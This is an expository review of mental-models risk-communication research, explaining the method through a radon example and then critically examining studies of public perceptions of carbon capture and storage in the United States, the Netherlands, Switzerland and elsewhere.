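# Mental-models studies of emerging technologies on which experts had not settled

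## What is a mental-models study, and what does it assume?

A mental-models study is a method for working out what to tell people about a hazard. Researchers set down what experts know about it, interview laypeople to find out what they believe, and then write a leaflet, film or web page that addresses the differences between the two. A "mental model" here is a person's set of beliefs about how something works, what causes what, and what could be done about it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method in the early 1990s, and the standard account is *Risk Communication* (2002), by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues.

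They complained that communicators typically ask technical experts what the public ought to hear, pass the draft around the office for approval, and blame the audience when the message fails, without ever finding out what the audience believed to begin with. Researchers have since used the method on dozens of problems, including vaccines, river floods and breast cancer.

### The five steps

Radon was an early test case. It is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium in the ground decays. It seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer.

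The work begins with the expert baseline, the account against which the researchers will later compare lay beliefs. They read the scientific literature, consult specialists, and usually draw the result as an influence diagram, in which arrows join the factors that matter. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, explain an arrow this way: knowing the first factor should change what you predict about the second. In a hazard diagram that nearly always means that the first affects the second. A very small diagram for radon could have eight arrows:

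- uranium in the ground → radon in the soil
- radon in the soil → radon level indoors
- cracks in the foundation → radon level indoors
- a fan that draws gas from under the floor → radon level indoors
- radon level indoors → radiation dose to the lungs
- hours spent at home → radiation dose to the lungs
- radiation dose to the lungs → lung cancer
- smoking → lung cancer

The diagram has to help householders decide what to do, so it includes the fan, which they can install even though they can do nothing about the uranium.

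The interviews come next, and they start with as open a question as possible. In a study of climate change in the early 1990s, the opening prompt was little more than "tell us about climate change". People brought up the ozone hole, spray cans and carbon dioxide, but rarely energy use. The researchers learned from these answers that people were conflating ozone depletion with global warming, as Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013) point out in *Assessing what to address in science communication*. A questionnaire that asked about energy use would have suggested to people that it was relevant. The interviewer asks more specific questions about exposure, effects and remedies only after people have run out of things to say. The interviewer must not correct anyone, which Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom have found especially hard for experts in the subject. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough,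 because new beliefs soon stop coming up. Two people then independently code each transcript against the expert baseline and add new codes for anything the baseline lacks.

Fifteen interviews can show that a belief exists but provide little evidence of how common it is. So the third step is to survey a larger group, with questions that use the interviewees' own wording. The survey can also show which beliefs are associated with which decisions. In one project on HIV, a few interviewees expressed mistaken ideas about how to use condoms. The survey found that these ideas were widespread, even among people who otherwise knew a lot, and that people who held them were more likely to have unsafe sex.

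The researchers then draft a communication that leaves out most of what the experts know and concentrates on common gaps and errors that affect what people do. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recall that people in the radon interviews thought the gas was a lasting contaminant, like the toxic materials at America's most polluted sites, though a householder can readily fix the problem. Someone with that belief who reads only that radon causes cancer will worry without learning about the remedy. Members of the audience read the draft and say aloud whatever comes to mind, and experts check that the simpler wording is still correct.

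The last step is to test the new communication, ideally in a randomised trial that assigns people by chance to receive either it or something else. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, stress that what the control group receives limits what the researchers can claim. If the control group reads nothing, a good result shows only that the communication works better than no communication.

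Not every account divides the method into five steps, though the work is much the same. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom count four because they treat the interviews and the survey as one step, while Kara Morgan and Fischhoff make the comparison a separate step and list no survey.

### Scoring what people say

The subtitle of Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, speaks of "completing and correcting" mental models, and two scores go with those two aims:

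Completeness = expert links the person mentions ÷ all links in the expert baseline

Accuracy = the person's links that the baseline supports ÷ all links the person mentions

Suppose an interviewee explains that radon comes up from the soil, enters houses through cracks, reaches the residents' lungs and gives them cancer. She has named four of the baseline's eight arrows, so her completeness is 50%. She adds that factory waste raises the level in houses, and that the gas soaks into the walls and stays for years. The baseline supports neither of these links, so her accuracy is four out of six, or 67%.

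The scores are useful, but they have two limitations. Every arrow counts the same, so forgetting the fan lowers her score no more than forgetting the uranium, though only the fan is useful to her. And if she mentions a link that is missing from the baseline, her accuracy score falls whether the link is false or the experts never thought of it. Experts do miss links; those working on food safety in Kenya wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant, but did not know that shoppers avoided the treated birds because they feared the chemical. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff advise adding such factors to the expert diagram, so the baseline is meant to change a little as the interviews come in.

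Telling an error from a disagreement can also take judgment. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom (1997) describes people who believe they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under a power line. Very strong fields do produce a sensation, but hardly anyone encounters them in daily life, so she concludes that the belief is "probably a misconception". She wrote "probably" even though the physics was well understood.

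### How good is the evidence that it works?

The evidence that the mental-models method produces effective communications is thinner than its reputation suggests. Boase and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, searched the literature in February 2014 and found over 100 empirical papers that used the method. Ninety of them did not produce a communication, and only 12 produced one and tested it. According to the review's abstract, all 12 tests used a control, but the fuller account in the text reports a control for only eight. The other four compared versions of their own material, scores before and after reading, or scores with what guessing would produce.

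Five of the 12 assigned people to groups at random. One of those five, on transplanting animal organs into humans, compared only different formats of the same material. That leaves four randomised comparisons with something made in another way, and their results are mixed:

| Communication | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radon brochures, United States | An existing brochure; an unrelated task | Readers knew more |
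| Booklet on mobile phone masts, Switzerland | A neutral text; a newspaper article | Readers knew more |
| Brochure on contraceptives, Germany | Another brochure | No difference in knowledge, attitudes or intentions |
| Video on sexually transmitted disease, United States | A book; a brochure | No difference in knowledge; less disease among viewers |

The video result is the most striking of the four. Boase and colleagues report that teenage girls in the control groups were twice as likely to be diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease as girls who watched the video. But the researchers had written the control book to carry the same information as the video. If the girls learned as much from the book as from the video, the difference may be due more to the medium than to the choice of content, which is what a mental-models study is meant to guide.

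Boase and colleagues report that all 12 studies found a positive effect on at least some measure. For the German brochure, the positive effect can only be that readers knew more after reading it than before, since the rival brochure did just as well. The reviewers also suspect that some trials with disappointing results were never published.

They found that researchers followed the five steps unevenly. Six of the 12 studies reported basing the communication on a comparison between expert and lay models, which is the central step of the method. Others gave little detail about their procedure beyond naming the method, and a Canadian study of fish diets ran its survey and its test together. Only four tested the communication on its intended audience; many of the rest used students or whoever was easy to recruit. The researchers often wrote both the communication and the knowledge questions,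 which biases the comparison in their favour. They also rarely knew how the rival material had been developed, so it is unclear whether a cheaper method would have worked as well.

It seems that people who read these communications usually know more afterwards, but it is much less clear whether the diagrams and interviews are the reason. The search is also more than a decade old. Doyle, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting mental models of science and risk for disaster communication*, looked at how researchers draw out people's mental models and also listed a lack of evaluation among the problems.

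### What the method takes for granted

A mental-models study needs laypeople who hold beliefs about the hazard, and an interviewer who can draw those beliefs out without planting them. Some laypeople had no beliefs even about radon. Bostrom cites a survey from the early 1990s in which 39% of people in the state of Georgia, and 60% of non-white residents, had not heard of it. Someone who has never heard of radon has no misconception to correct, but if asked about it, she may well guess from the sound of the word, and the coder will record the guess as a belief. When hardly anyone has heard of a technology, most interviewees have no existing beliefs about it, and researchers have often had to brief them before asking what they think.

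The comparison also needs experts who share an account good enough to serve as the standard. Sometimes such an account is easy to find. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, a study of COVID-19, took its expert model from the web pages of Norway's public health institute. But Bostrom lists many reasons why experts disagree about risk. Two experts can agree on every probability and still rank hazards differently, because one looks at the worst case and the other at the average loss. She cites research by Barke and Jenkins-Smith, who found that life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and that university scientists saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants.

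Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on which arrows belong in an influence diagram. Disagreement about whether to include an arrow is a bigger problem because it affects how interviewees are scored. If experts were split over whether household doses of radon cause lung cancer, the scores of the earlier interviewee with six links would depend on whether the researchers kept that arrow. Removing it would lower her accuracy from 67% to 50% and her completeness from 50% to 43%, though her answers had not changed. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin say that on contested topics the panel must include experts with opposing views. That makes the panel fairer, but it does not settle which version of the diagram to score her against, and researchers have had to devise other ways of handling the split.

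Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014) devoted a handbook chapter to fitting the method to new technologies, in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*. Researchers have tried the method, or similar ones, on five subjects where both assumptions were doubtful. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means capturing carbon dioxide from power plants or industry and storing it deep underground. Nanotechnology involves making and using materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, where familiar substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away from it, most often by putting particles into the stratosphere. Synthetic biology involves designing and building biological parts and organisms, including ones that do not occur in nature. The fifth subject, nuclear waste, differs from the others because nearly everyone has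 heard of it, but some of it stays dangerous for many thousands of years and no expert has watched a repository last that long.

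## How do you interview people about a technology they have not heard of?

The researchers who applied the mental-models method to carbon capture and storage decided against the usual interview because the public knew too little about the subject for open questions to work. Keith (2001) explained this in *Public Perception of Industrial Carbon Management*, a set of slides on work at Carnegie Mellon with Claire Palmgren and Granger Morgan. Keith also distrusted fixed questionnaires, because experts use different words from laypeople and may not understand how laypeople think.

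So the team gave people a short briefing to read and interviewed them afterwards. ClimateXChange's 2026 literature review, *Public perceptions of carbon capture and storage*, found that the public still generally knows little about CCS and mostly feels neutral about it.

### Reading the briefing aloud

Participants in the Carnegie Mellon pilot read the briefing out loud so that the interviewer could hear how they interpreted each sentence. The interviewer then asked open questions, following the usual rule against correcting participants. Interviews lasted 45 minutes, and the design also included a one-hour group discussion. Keith conceded that the briefing "inevitably shapes the results" but hoped that loose questioning and the group discussion would reduce its influence.

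The 11 participants were university staff without degrees in science or engineering, seven women and four men aged 21 to 63. None was an active environmentalist. At first, four liked the idea of storage, three disliked it, two were ambivalent and two felt they knew too little to say. When they talked about what might go wrong, eight mentioned harmful effects, seven thought storage would replace one problem with another, and four said that nobody knew enough yet to go ahead.

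In 2001 engineers were still considering injecting the gas into the deep ocean as well as into rock. Participants made two and a half times as many comments about the ocean as about the rock. Several worried about sea creatures that nobody had studied. But only two of the 11 said outright that they preferred storage in rock.

The most useful finding was that people fitted the new technology into categories they already had, such as pollution, household rubbish, chemical waste and nuclear waste. One participant thought it sounded almost like nuclear waste, which somebody puts away and promises will be safe for ever. That comparison was the participant's own, unless the briefing had made it first.

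Other answers are weaker evidence of what people thought before the interview. The interviewer raised critics' worries about slow leaks over a long time and a sudden large release. Slow leaks troubled few people; one reasoned that losing one or two percent of the gas was much better than releasing all of it. A sudden release frightened people, and they mentioned the *Titanic* and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They might never have thought of a sudden release if the interviewer had not described one.

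The pilot tested whether briefed interviews would produce anything worth analysing, and they did. Its eleven participants all worked for the same university as the researchers, so their answers can't show how Americans in general would react.

### Adding detail in two stages

Palmgren, Morgan, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Keith published the full study in 2004 as *Initial public perceptions of deep geological and oceanic disposal of carbon dioxide*. They interviewed 18 people without technical training, who discussed the technologies first after receiving basic information and again after receiving specific details. The team then used the beliefs that came up to write a questionnaire for 126 people, and included questions about their opinions of the technologies.

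Few participants had heard of CCS, and after reading about it they focused more on its risks than its benefits, as Bruine de Bruin and Morgan (2019) recall in *Reflections on an Interdisciplinary Collaboration To Inform Public Understanding of Climate Change*. Participants again brought up nuclear waste. They considered ocean injection more of a problem than storage in rock, and some suspected that burying the gas would only delay the problem. Detailed information did not reassure them. In *Developing communications about CCS*, Bruine de Bruin, Mayer and Morgan (2015) cite the study for the concern that CCS may lose public support as people learn more about it.

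A British study from the same year, *The public perception of carbon dioxide capture and storage in the UK*, found opinion moving the other way. Shackley, McLachlan and Gough (2004) held a series of meetings with two citizen panels and surveyed 212 people face to face. When people first heard of CCS, with no explanation of its purpose, most had no opinion or a somewhat negative one. After learning even a little about its role in cutting emissions, they slightly supported it.

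The two results are probably compatible. The British respondents learned what the technology was for, while the American interviewees, in their second stage, learned more about how it would work, which gave them more to worry about. If that is the explanation, a researcher can make first reactions more positive or more negative by choosing which facts to add.

### Pictures of the storage site

Lasse Wallquist, Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist, working in Switzerland, paid closer attention to how people imagined the storage itself. For *Lay concepts on CCS deployment in Switzerland* (2009), they interviewed laypeople to collect their ideas about the technology. In their 2010 study of knowledge and misconceptions, they put such ideas to a representative sample of 654 Swiss residents, covering how people thought the rock held the gas, how it might leak, and how the technology would affect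 the economy and society. They then identified which ideas went with seeing more risk or more benefit.

People who pictured the carbon dioxide storage site as a container under too much pressure saw more risk. Those who better understood how storage works saw more benefit, and people who knew more about carbon dioxide itself tended to see less risk and less benefit.

Unlike the radon diagram, whose arrows join causes to effects in the world, the Swiss map joins beliefs to attitudes, so it can pick out the misconceptions that seem to matter for acceptance. Wallquist, Visschers and colleagues (2011), in *Adapting communication to the public's intuitive understanding of CCS*, addressed what communicators should do about these misconceptions. But a survey at one point in time cannot show whether the belief or the attitude came first. A person who already dislikes the idea of buried gas may be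 quicker to imagine a tank about to burst.

### Opinions that lasted twelve minutes

Daamen, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues at Leiden University studied how people answer survey questions about a technology when no one has explained it to them first (*Pseudo-opinions on CCS technologies*, 2009). They questioned 327 Dutch people in December 2004. When asked what carbon dioxide was, 38% did not choose "a greenhouse gas" from the list of answers. Three-quarters said they had no idea what "CO2 capture, transport and storage" meant.

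The survey then asked people to grade six CCS technologies on the Dutch school scale, which runs from 1 to 10, with 6 as a bare pass. They could also answer "no opinion". One of the technologies pumps carbon dioxide into coal beds to drive out methane. 91% of people said they had never heard of it, and 56% of the whole sample had never heard of it but graded it anyway. Researchers call an answer like this a pseudo-opinion, meaning that it changes easily and doesn't reflect a real view.

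The same people then read a few lines about global warming and how CCS could help, and about 12 minutes after the first grading they graded the six technologies again. The correlation between first and second grades was around 0.35, so the first grade accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the second. The average grade rose for all six, though for one the rise was small enough to be due to chance. A year later, with 300 other people, the team replaced the information with a slightly annoying and unrelated task, and the average fell for four of the six. Daamen and colleagues conclude that such grades are "totally worthless" for predicting what the public will think.

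Their remedy was the information-choice questionnaire, a survey with a long briefing built in. Other Dutch researchers had developed it in the 1980s for a debate about electricity generation. de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij (2009), in *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies*, gave one to 995 people in late 2004. Participants were asked to imagine choosing which CCS technology the Netherlands should use to cut its emissions by 20%. They first read about nine consequences of global warming and five of CCS. For each technology, they then read a description and 8 to 12 further consequences, rating each consequence from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage) before grading the technology as a whole. For one that makes electricity from natural gas in fuel cells, they rated the large cut in emissions +6.5 on average and the price rise, about a fifth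 for households, −3.9.

Because the ordinary survey and the information-choice questionnaire used the same six technologies and the same grades, their averages can go side by side:

| Technology, each with CCS | No briefing | After a few lines on the purpose | After the full briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power stations | 5.72 | 6.22 | 6.23 |
| Electricity from gas in fuel cells | 6.08 | 6.38 | 6.51 |
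| Hydrogen from coal | 5.83 | 6.37 | 6.27 |
| Hydrogen from gas in large plants | 6.23 | 6.50 | 6.35 |
| Methane from coal beds | 5.61 | 6.45 | 5.94 |
| Hydrogen from gas for vehicles | 6.11 | 6.22 | 6.46 |

The first two columns come from one sample and the last from another, so small differences mean little. The average grade across all six technologies was 5.9 with no briefing, 6.4 after a few sentences about the benefits, and 6.3 after the full briefing. The few sentences therefore raised the average grade for CCS about as much as a long and careful account of costs and dangers. The clearest exception is methane from coal beds, which was graded half a point lower after the full briefing, so the details mattered there.

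The long briefing was supposed to produce lasting opinions. The 2009 paper does not test whether it did, because it reports no second round of grades from the people who had read the briefing. Their ratings of the separate consequences only moderately predicted their overall grades. De Best-Waldhober and colleagues suggest that the briefing may have left out arguments that mattered to people, or that people had not quite made up their minds.

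Depending on the technology, between 1.4% and 6.4% of participants found it so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it. In the full report of the project, *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation*, de Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006) thought it unlikely that many Dutch residents would object. In 2010 the Dutch government abandoned a plan to store carbon dioxide under the town of Barendrecht after fierce local opposition. The survey had asked about national policy, not about a store beneath people's own houses, so the opposition does not refute it. The researchers had also said that they were measuring potential support from a public that knew the pros and cons, but such a measure is of limited use for predicting what the actual public will do.

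### Who writes the briefing?

To prepare its text, the Leiden team interviewed 14 experts from ministries, research institutes, the gas industry and an environmental group, and seven experts checked the resulting document. Psychologists rewrote it in plain language, and the team tested it on 23 teenagers from a lower-level secondary school and 100 ordinary adults. A separate committee reviewed several drafts and judged the final version valid, impartial and even-handed.

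The papers describe that committee as independent, which is an overstatement. The report's acknowledgements list 11 members. Two came from Shell, three from government ministries and three from the two bodies that had funded the research. None came from an environmental group. One member had also helped to choose the six technologies. The text was not obviously slanted, since it mentioned small earthquakes and possible damage to basements. Still, a different committee might have objected to the question, which offered a choice between only six versions of CCS, or to the order, which put nine consequences of global warming before any mention of a remedy.

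Single words can also affect how people respond. Keith's slides list dictionary meanings for "sequestration", "disposal" and "storage". People dispose of things they don't want and store things they want to keep. The 2004 American paper has "disposal" in its title, while the Dutch questionnaires used "storage". A participant who compares CCS to a rubbish dump just after reading the word "disposal" may be echoing the researchers' wording.

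Mayer and Bruine de Bruin wrote their chapter on new technologies for practitioners who face problems like these. It explains the standard method step by step, then discusses four challenges and ways to meet them. The main adaptation, shown in their own materials on CCS, was to let the audience help write the briefing. The team used pilot interviews with experts and laypeople to choose the topics. Other laypeople then read drafts aloud and suggested changes, and specialists checked the facts. Readers wanted to know how long a power plant lasts, which the engineers had left out because they had already counted it in the costs. Readers also complained of too much information at once, so the team handed out the sheets one at a time.

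Readers can find gaps and bad wording this way, but they cannot tell when a sentence takes one side in a dispute among specialists, so the choice of experts still matters.

### Telling prior beliefs from supplied ones

A briefed interview measures how people use their existing beliefs about other things to make sense of a text. This is useful because most people who hear of a new technology will first meet it in a text or a broadcast. But the briefing undermines the scores from the standard method. Suppose the expert baseline has ten arrows and the briefing states five of them. An interviewee repeats four of those and adds one correct arrow of her own. Her completeness is 50%, but four of her five arrows came from the briefing. She named one of the five arrows that the briefing left out, and that 20% is a better measure of what she brought to the interview.

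To calculate it, researchers have to record whether each belief came from the briefing, an interviewer's prompt or neither. In the pilot, the comparison with nuclear waste would probably count as the participants' own, but the fear of a sudden release would not.

A briefing can also remove the beliefs the researchers are looking for. If it explains how rock holds the gas, an interviewee who would otherwise have pictured a tank about to burst may never mention that image. Someone who then designs a leaflet for uninformed readers will not know to correct that misconception.

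Giving people information in stages, as Palmgren and colleagues did, lets researchers see how answers change after the second batch, but it can't show what people believed before the first. The Dutch grades, which fell after a tedious task, suggest that answers may also change for reasons unrelated to the new information. To rule that out, researchers need a second group who answer twice and are given no information in between.

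Another option is to ask people how they feel before they read anything, but the results are hard to interpret. Bruine de Bruin and Wong-Parodi, in *The Role of Initial Affective Impressions in Responses to Educational Communications* (2014), asked 251 people from American states with coal-fired power plants how they felt about CCS, before and after reading a balanced text. The correlation between the two answers was 0.39, which they describe as evidence that first feelings persist. Daamen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.35 and described it as evidence that first grades are worthless. The studies differ in their questions, samples and texts, but the two correlations are nearly the same. Squaring them shows that the first answer accounts for roughly 12% to 15% of the variation in the second. People seem to have a faint leaning before they know anything, which is worth recording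 but too weak to call an opinion. The first answer predicted the second better among people who thought they knew a fair amount about CCS.

Researchers can also write several briefings and assign them at random. Bruine de Bruin and Wong-Parodi did something close to this in a second experiment, with 320 people who said they knew little about CCS. Each person read one argument for or against CCS, such as that it would or would not create construction jobs, and wrote a sentence or two about it. The two groups' feelings then differed by 1.33 points on a scale from 1 to 7. After everyone read the same balanced text, the gap shrank to 0.36. The groups did about equally well on a later knowledge test, but those who had first read a favourable argument responded to the balanced text more favourably.

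Bruine de Bruin and Wong-Parodi stress that a gap remained, and since they assigned the arguments at random, the arguments must have caused it. But nearly three-quarters of the gap disappeared, either because the balanced text corrected it or because the effect of one thin sentence wore off. Both explanations support using more than one briefing. A belief that turns up whichever version people read is more likely to be their own, and the difference between versions shows how much the wording contributes. However, splitting eighteen interviews among three briefings leaves only six for each, so this is probably better done in the survey.

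Group discussion, which Keith hoped would weaken the briefing's influence, helps less with this problem. It replaces some of the researchers' influence with that of the other participants, and one confident speaker can introduce everyone to the comparison with nuclear waste. Groups are better for finding out which arguments people raise, before using a survey to measure how many share them. *Public Attitudes Toward Geological Disposal of Carbon Dioxide in Canada* (Sharp 2005) used focus groups first and then a national survey.

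The largest gap in the early briefings, which participants themselves pointed out, was the lack of alternatives to CCS. The researchers had set out to ask the Americans only about CCS, but many wanted to discuss it alongside wind and solar power, so the team wrote brochures that compared ten technologies. *How the Dutch evaluate CCS options* (de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues, 2008) reports on a new information-choice questionnaire in the Netherlands. Greenpeace, WWF and a Dutch environmental group helped to set its question in 2007. This time the 971 participants could also choose wind, biomass, nuclear power or greater efficiency, and they gave the two CCS options average grades of 5.3, a fail, and 5.9, which rounds up to a bare pass.

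## Did views of carbon storage change when people could compare it with alternatives?

Comparing CCS with other ways of cutting emissions seems to have had opposite effects in two countries. In Pittsburgh, people who made the comparison accepted CCS more readily than the earlier American interviewees, who had read in detail only about CCS. In the Netherlands, de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues concluded in *Informed public opinions on CCS in comparison to other mitigation options* that the comparison made people less positive about CCS, though few firmly rejected it. The most likely reason is that the two groups compared CCS with different alternatives.

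### Ten technologies in the same format

The Carnegie Mellon team chose ten technologies that Pennsylvania could realistically build over the next 25 years. Four were coal plants: an older type and a newer type that first turns coal into gas, each with and without CCS. The other six were natural gas, nuclear power, wind, solar panels, biomass, and reducing electricity use through efficiency.

Lauren Fleishman, a doctoral student who later published as Lauren Mayer, drafted the sheets with Granger Morgan and specialists in each technology. Every sheet had the same 12 headings, including cost, safety, reliability, noise, land use and carbon dioxide released. People find it easier to judge an unfamiliar quantity when they can see it beside others. Two more sheets compared all ten technologies on cost, with a simple graphic showing the uncertainty, and on five pollutants.

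Eleven people without technical training tested the drafts, and the team revised the text after every few interviews. The team made "Lifespan" a heading because readers had asked about it. Readers also helped the team explain that wind power cannot supply electricity steadily "because sometimes the wind is not blowing". Bruine de Bruin and Morgan recall that she pushed for simpler wording, he pushed to keep the technical detail, and Fleishman settled many of the arguments by reporting what readers had understood.

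A description of carbon capture and storage (CCS) by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needed almost 18 years of schooling to read, and the researchers' simplified version needed about four. But the simplified version says only that CCS puts carbon dioxide deep in the ground, leaving out the original's mention of "long-term isolation from the atmosphere". How long the gas is meant to stay there is one of the public's main doubts.

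The expert baseline for radon was a diagram of causes, whereas these sheets amount to a table with 10 rows and 12 columns. Specialists can fill in such a table without agreeing on which technology is best, because readers weigh the options themselves. For a later version, the team brought together experts on fossil fuels, CCS, renewables and efficiency to review the calculations, and noted in the materials where experts disagreed. Somebody still had to decide which technologies to include and how much of each was feasible.

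### Advising the governor

Fleishman, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan (2010), in *Informed Public Preferences for Electricity Portfolios with CCS and Other Low‐Carbon Technologies*, tried the sheets on 60 people from community groups in Pittsburgh. The detailed figures here come from their working paper, *Public Preferences of Electricity Portfolios with CCS and Other Low-Carbon Technologies*, which covers 54 participants. Almost two-thirds of the 54 were women, and almost two-thirds had a university degree.

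Participants imagined that Congress had passed a law limiting carbon dioxide from new power plants, and that the governor of Pennsylvania wanted their advice on what to build. They read the sheets at home and ranked the ten technologies. They then answered 15 true-or-false questions on points that earlier readers had often misunderstood, and got 90% right on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The score shows that they could follow the material, but they presumably had the sheets in front of them and nobody had tested them beforehand, so it doesn't show how much they had learned.

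At workshops of four to nine people, the researchers went over the mistakes and introduced seven ready-made combinations of power plants. Each combination would release 70% less carbon dioxide than building only the older kind of coal plant. Participants ranked the combinations individually, then as a group, then individually again.

Efficiency came first among the single technologies, followed by nuclear power, newer coal plants with CCS, and wind. Older coal plants with CCS came eighth, ahead of only the two kinds of coal plant without it. The final ranking of the combinations was:

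| Place | Share of new electricity |
|---|---|
| 1 | Newer coal with CCS 25%, nuclear 21%, gas 20%, older coal 17%, wind 10%, efficiency 7% |
| 2 | Newer coal with CCS 83%, newer coal without CCS 17% |
| 3 | Gas 48%, newer coal with CCS 20%, wind 13%, efficiency 13%, older coal 5%, solar 1% |
| 4 | Gas 66%, efficiency 13%, wind 10%, biomass 6%, solar 5% |
| 5 | Gas 66%, wind 34% |
| 6 | Nuclear 70%, older coal 30% |
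| 7 | Older coal with CCS 81%, older coal without CCS 19% |

The combinations in second and last place both got more than 80% of their electricity from coal with CCS, so attitudes to storage can hardly explain the gap between them. The newer coal plants may have looked better on the sheets. The sheets also labelled them "Advanced Coal" and the older ones "Traditional Coal", and used "Advanced" for the nuclear plants as well. Fleishman and colleagues admit that the names alone could have produced the preference for the newer coal plants.

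After discussion, none of the ten technologies changed significantly in the rankings, and only one of the seven combinations did. Bruine de Bruin and Morgan regard this stability as what one would expect from informed people, and the rankings do look more stable than the Dutch grades that shifted within 12 minutes. However, participants could see their earlier technology rankings on the sheet when they made the later ones, so some of the agreement may come from people sticking to what they had written.

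At the end, the researchers asked about CCS by itself. The average answer was 4.72 on a scale from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely favour), just above neutral. These answers did not correlate significantly with how people had ranked the options that included CCS. People could evidently rank CCS near the top without liking it much, which the researchers call "reluctant acceptance".

### Letting people build their own mix

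Seven ready-made combinations gave people limited choice, so the team built a computer tool that let them make their own. *Informed Public Choices for Low-Carbon Electricity Portfolios Using a Computer Decision Tool* (Mayer, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan, 2014) reports a test of the tool in early 2011 with 69 people from the Pittsburgh area, whose average age was 54. Participants moved sliders to set the share of each technology and saw the effects on emissions, electricity bills, health costs, land and water. The tool accepted only combinations that produced 60 terawatt-hours a year and emitted half as much carbon dioxide as continuing with the state's existing mix.

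Participants again scored 90% on the homework questions, and 93% on a test of whether they could operate the tool. Each built three combinations, chose a favourite, discussed it with the group and could then revise it. The most common choice combined efficiency, nuclear power, gas, coal with CCS, and wind. Before the discussion, 31% chose that set, and 38% did afterwards. Only the share for efficiency changed significantly. About 60% of people included nuclear power, gas, and coal with CCS, the three large, steady sources on offer.

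### Why was CCS more acceptable this time?

Bruine de Bruin and Morgan's explanation is that people who read about one technology dwell on its risks, while people who read about ten can see that all ten have risks. A specific goal also gives readers something to judge the risks against.

This is plausible, but having alternatives was not enough by itself. The 2004 American study had also asked people to rank combinations of power sources, and the ones with CCS came last. According to the working paper, those participants had read about the risks of CCS but had no similar information about the alternatives and no cost comparison. Several of their favourite combinations got half their electricity from wind or solar power alone, which the later team considered infeasible. The later participants could choose a coal plant with a more attractive name, and they also learned about the drawbacks of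 the alternatives.

They also agreed somewhat more strongly that climate change was a serious problem. None of the studies randomly assigned people to read about CCS alone or alongside alternatives, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from the format.

Participants in the Dutch survey compared CCS with a different set of alternatives. *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands*, the final account of that survey, reports that participants were asked how to halve emissions by 2030. They rated most of the alternatives fairly well, and few put CCS among their three favourites. Their list did not include coal without CCS. The Pittsburgh list did, and coal without CCS took the bottom two places, so CCS was bound to look better than some of the alternatives there.

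### Does the menu decide the answer?

A critic could argue that the Pittsburgh study's design determined much of its result. No ready-made combination took more than 34% of its electricity from renewables. The computer tool automatically added a watt of gas capacity as backup for every watt of wind or solar capacity. Gas drilling was spreading quickly around Pittsburgh at the time, and Mayer and colleagues suggest that people who disliked drilling may have avoided wind and solar power because of the gas backup. The tool also used current prices for plants that the state would build over 25 years. It made no allowance for falling costs, and solar power has since become far cheaper.

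The fixed goal also mattered. When the first group of participants rated 15 social and economic issues, reducing climate change came tenth. Yet on their first reading of the sheets, they rated carbon dioxide as the most important item, and their rankings followed emissions much more closely than cost. Solar power cost almost five times as much as the other options but ranked above three of the four kinds of coal plant. The researchers see this as a sign that people understood the task, but it is also a sign that the task's goal led them to prioritize emissions.

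The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies largely fund, paid for the work together with the National Science Foundation. Three of the seven ready-made combinations followed EPRI's own scenarios, and the winning combination was modelled on its "full portfolio". Bruine de Bruin and Morgan acknowledge that a technology's proponents may want to present it alongside feasible alternatives, because doing so might "maybe, just maybe" increase acceptance. EPRI's involvement is a reason to want someone with other interests to choose the options, though it doesn't make the sheets false.

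The team can reasonably defend the limits, because a power grid has to work when the wind drops, and a survey that leaves this out will collect preferences that no government can carry out. Asking about CCS alone isn't neutral either, since people can then compare it with having no problem to solve. Mayer and colleagues say that they wanted to improve people's decisions rather than influence their preferences, and they list their own judgments about what to include as a limitation. They also warn that the figures were right for Pennsylvania in 2011 and would need updating for use elsewhere.

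I find their other evidence less convincing.

Mayer and colleagues note that their participants reached much the same conclusions as most energy experts, but those experts' assumptions were built into the tool. In the homework, people with stronger environmental attitudes ranked solar power higher and older coal with CCS lower. The study detected no such link with attitudes in the combinations people built. Mayer and colleagues present this as an absence of bias, but a tool for expressing informed preferences should let people express their values, and the tool's limits may have left little room for that. With only 69 participants, the study could also have missed a modest link.

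A German replication provides better evidence against the claim that the format produces the result. In *Public evaluation of electricity technologies and future low-carbon portfolios*, Scheer, Konrad and Scheel (2013) ran 15 groups with 130 people, using similar sheets and ranking tasks. The Germans clearly favoured renewables, whereas the Americans had ranked nuclear power and CCS highly, so the procedure doesn't push everyone towards CCS. But the options had also changed. There were now 12 technologies, five of them renewable, and the nuclear plants were the existing kind rather than "Advanced" ones. National opinion and the new options could both have contributed to the different rankings.

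### When information did not reassure people

For *Public Perceptions of CCS* (2010), Upham, Roberts and colleagues held one discussion group in each of six countries (Britain, the Netherlands, Poland, Germany, Belgium and Spain). The 58 participants watched a specially made film in stages, covering the technology, the reasons for it and the arguments about it, and received information about their country's energy sources. Their concerns persisted, and many moved from uncertainty to opposition. They saw CCS as a way of prolonging dependence on fossil fuels, doubted that the gas would stay underground for thousands of years, and distrusted information that they thought came from industry or government.

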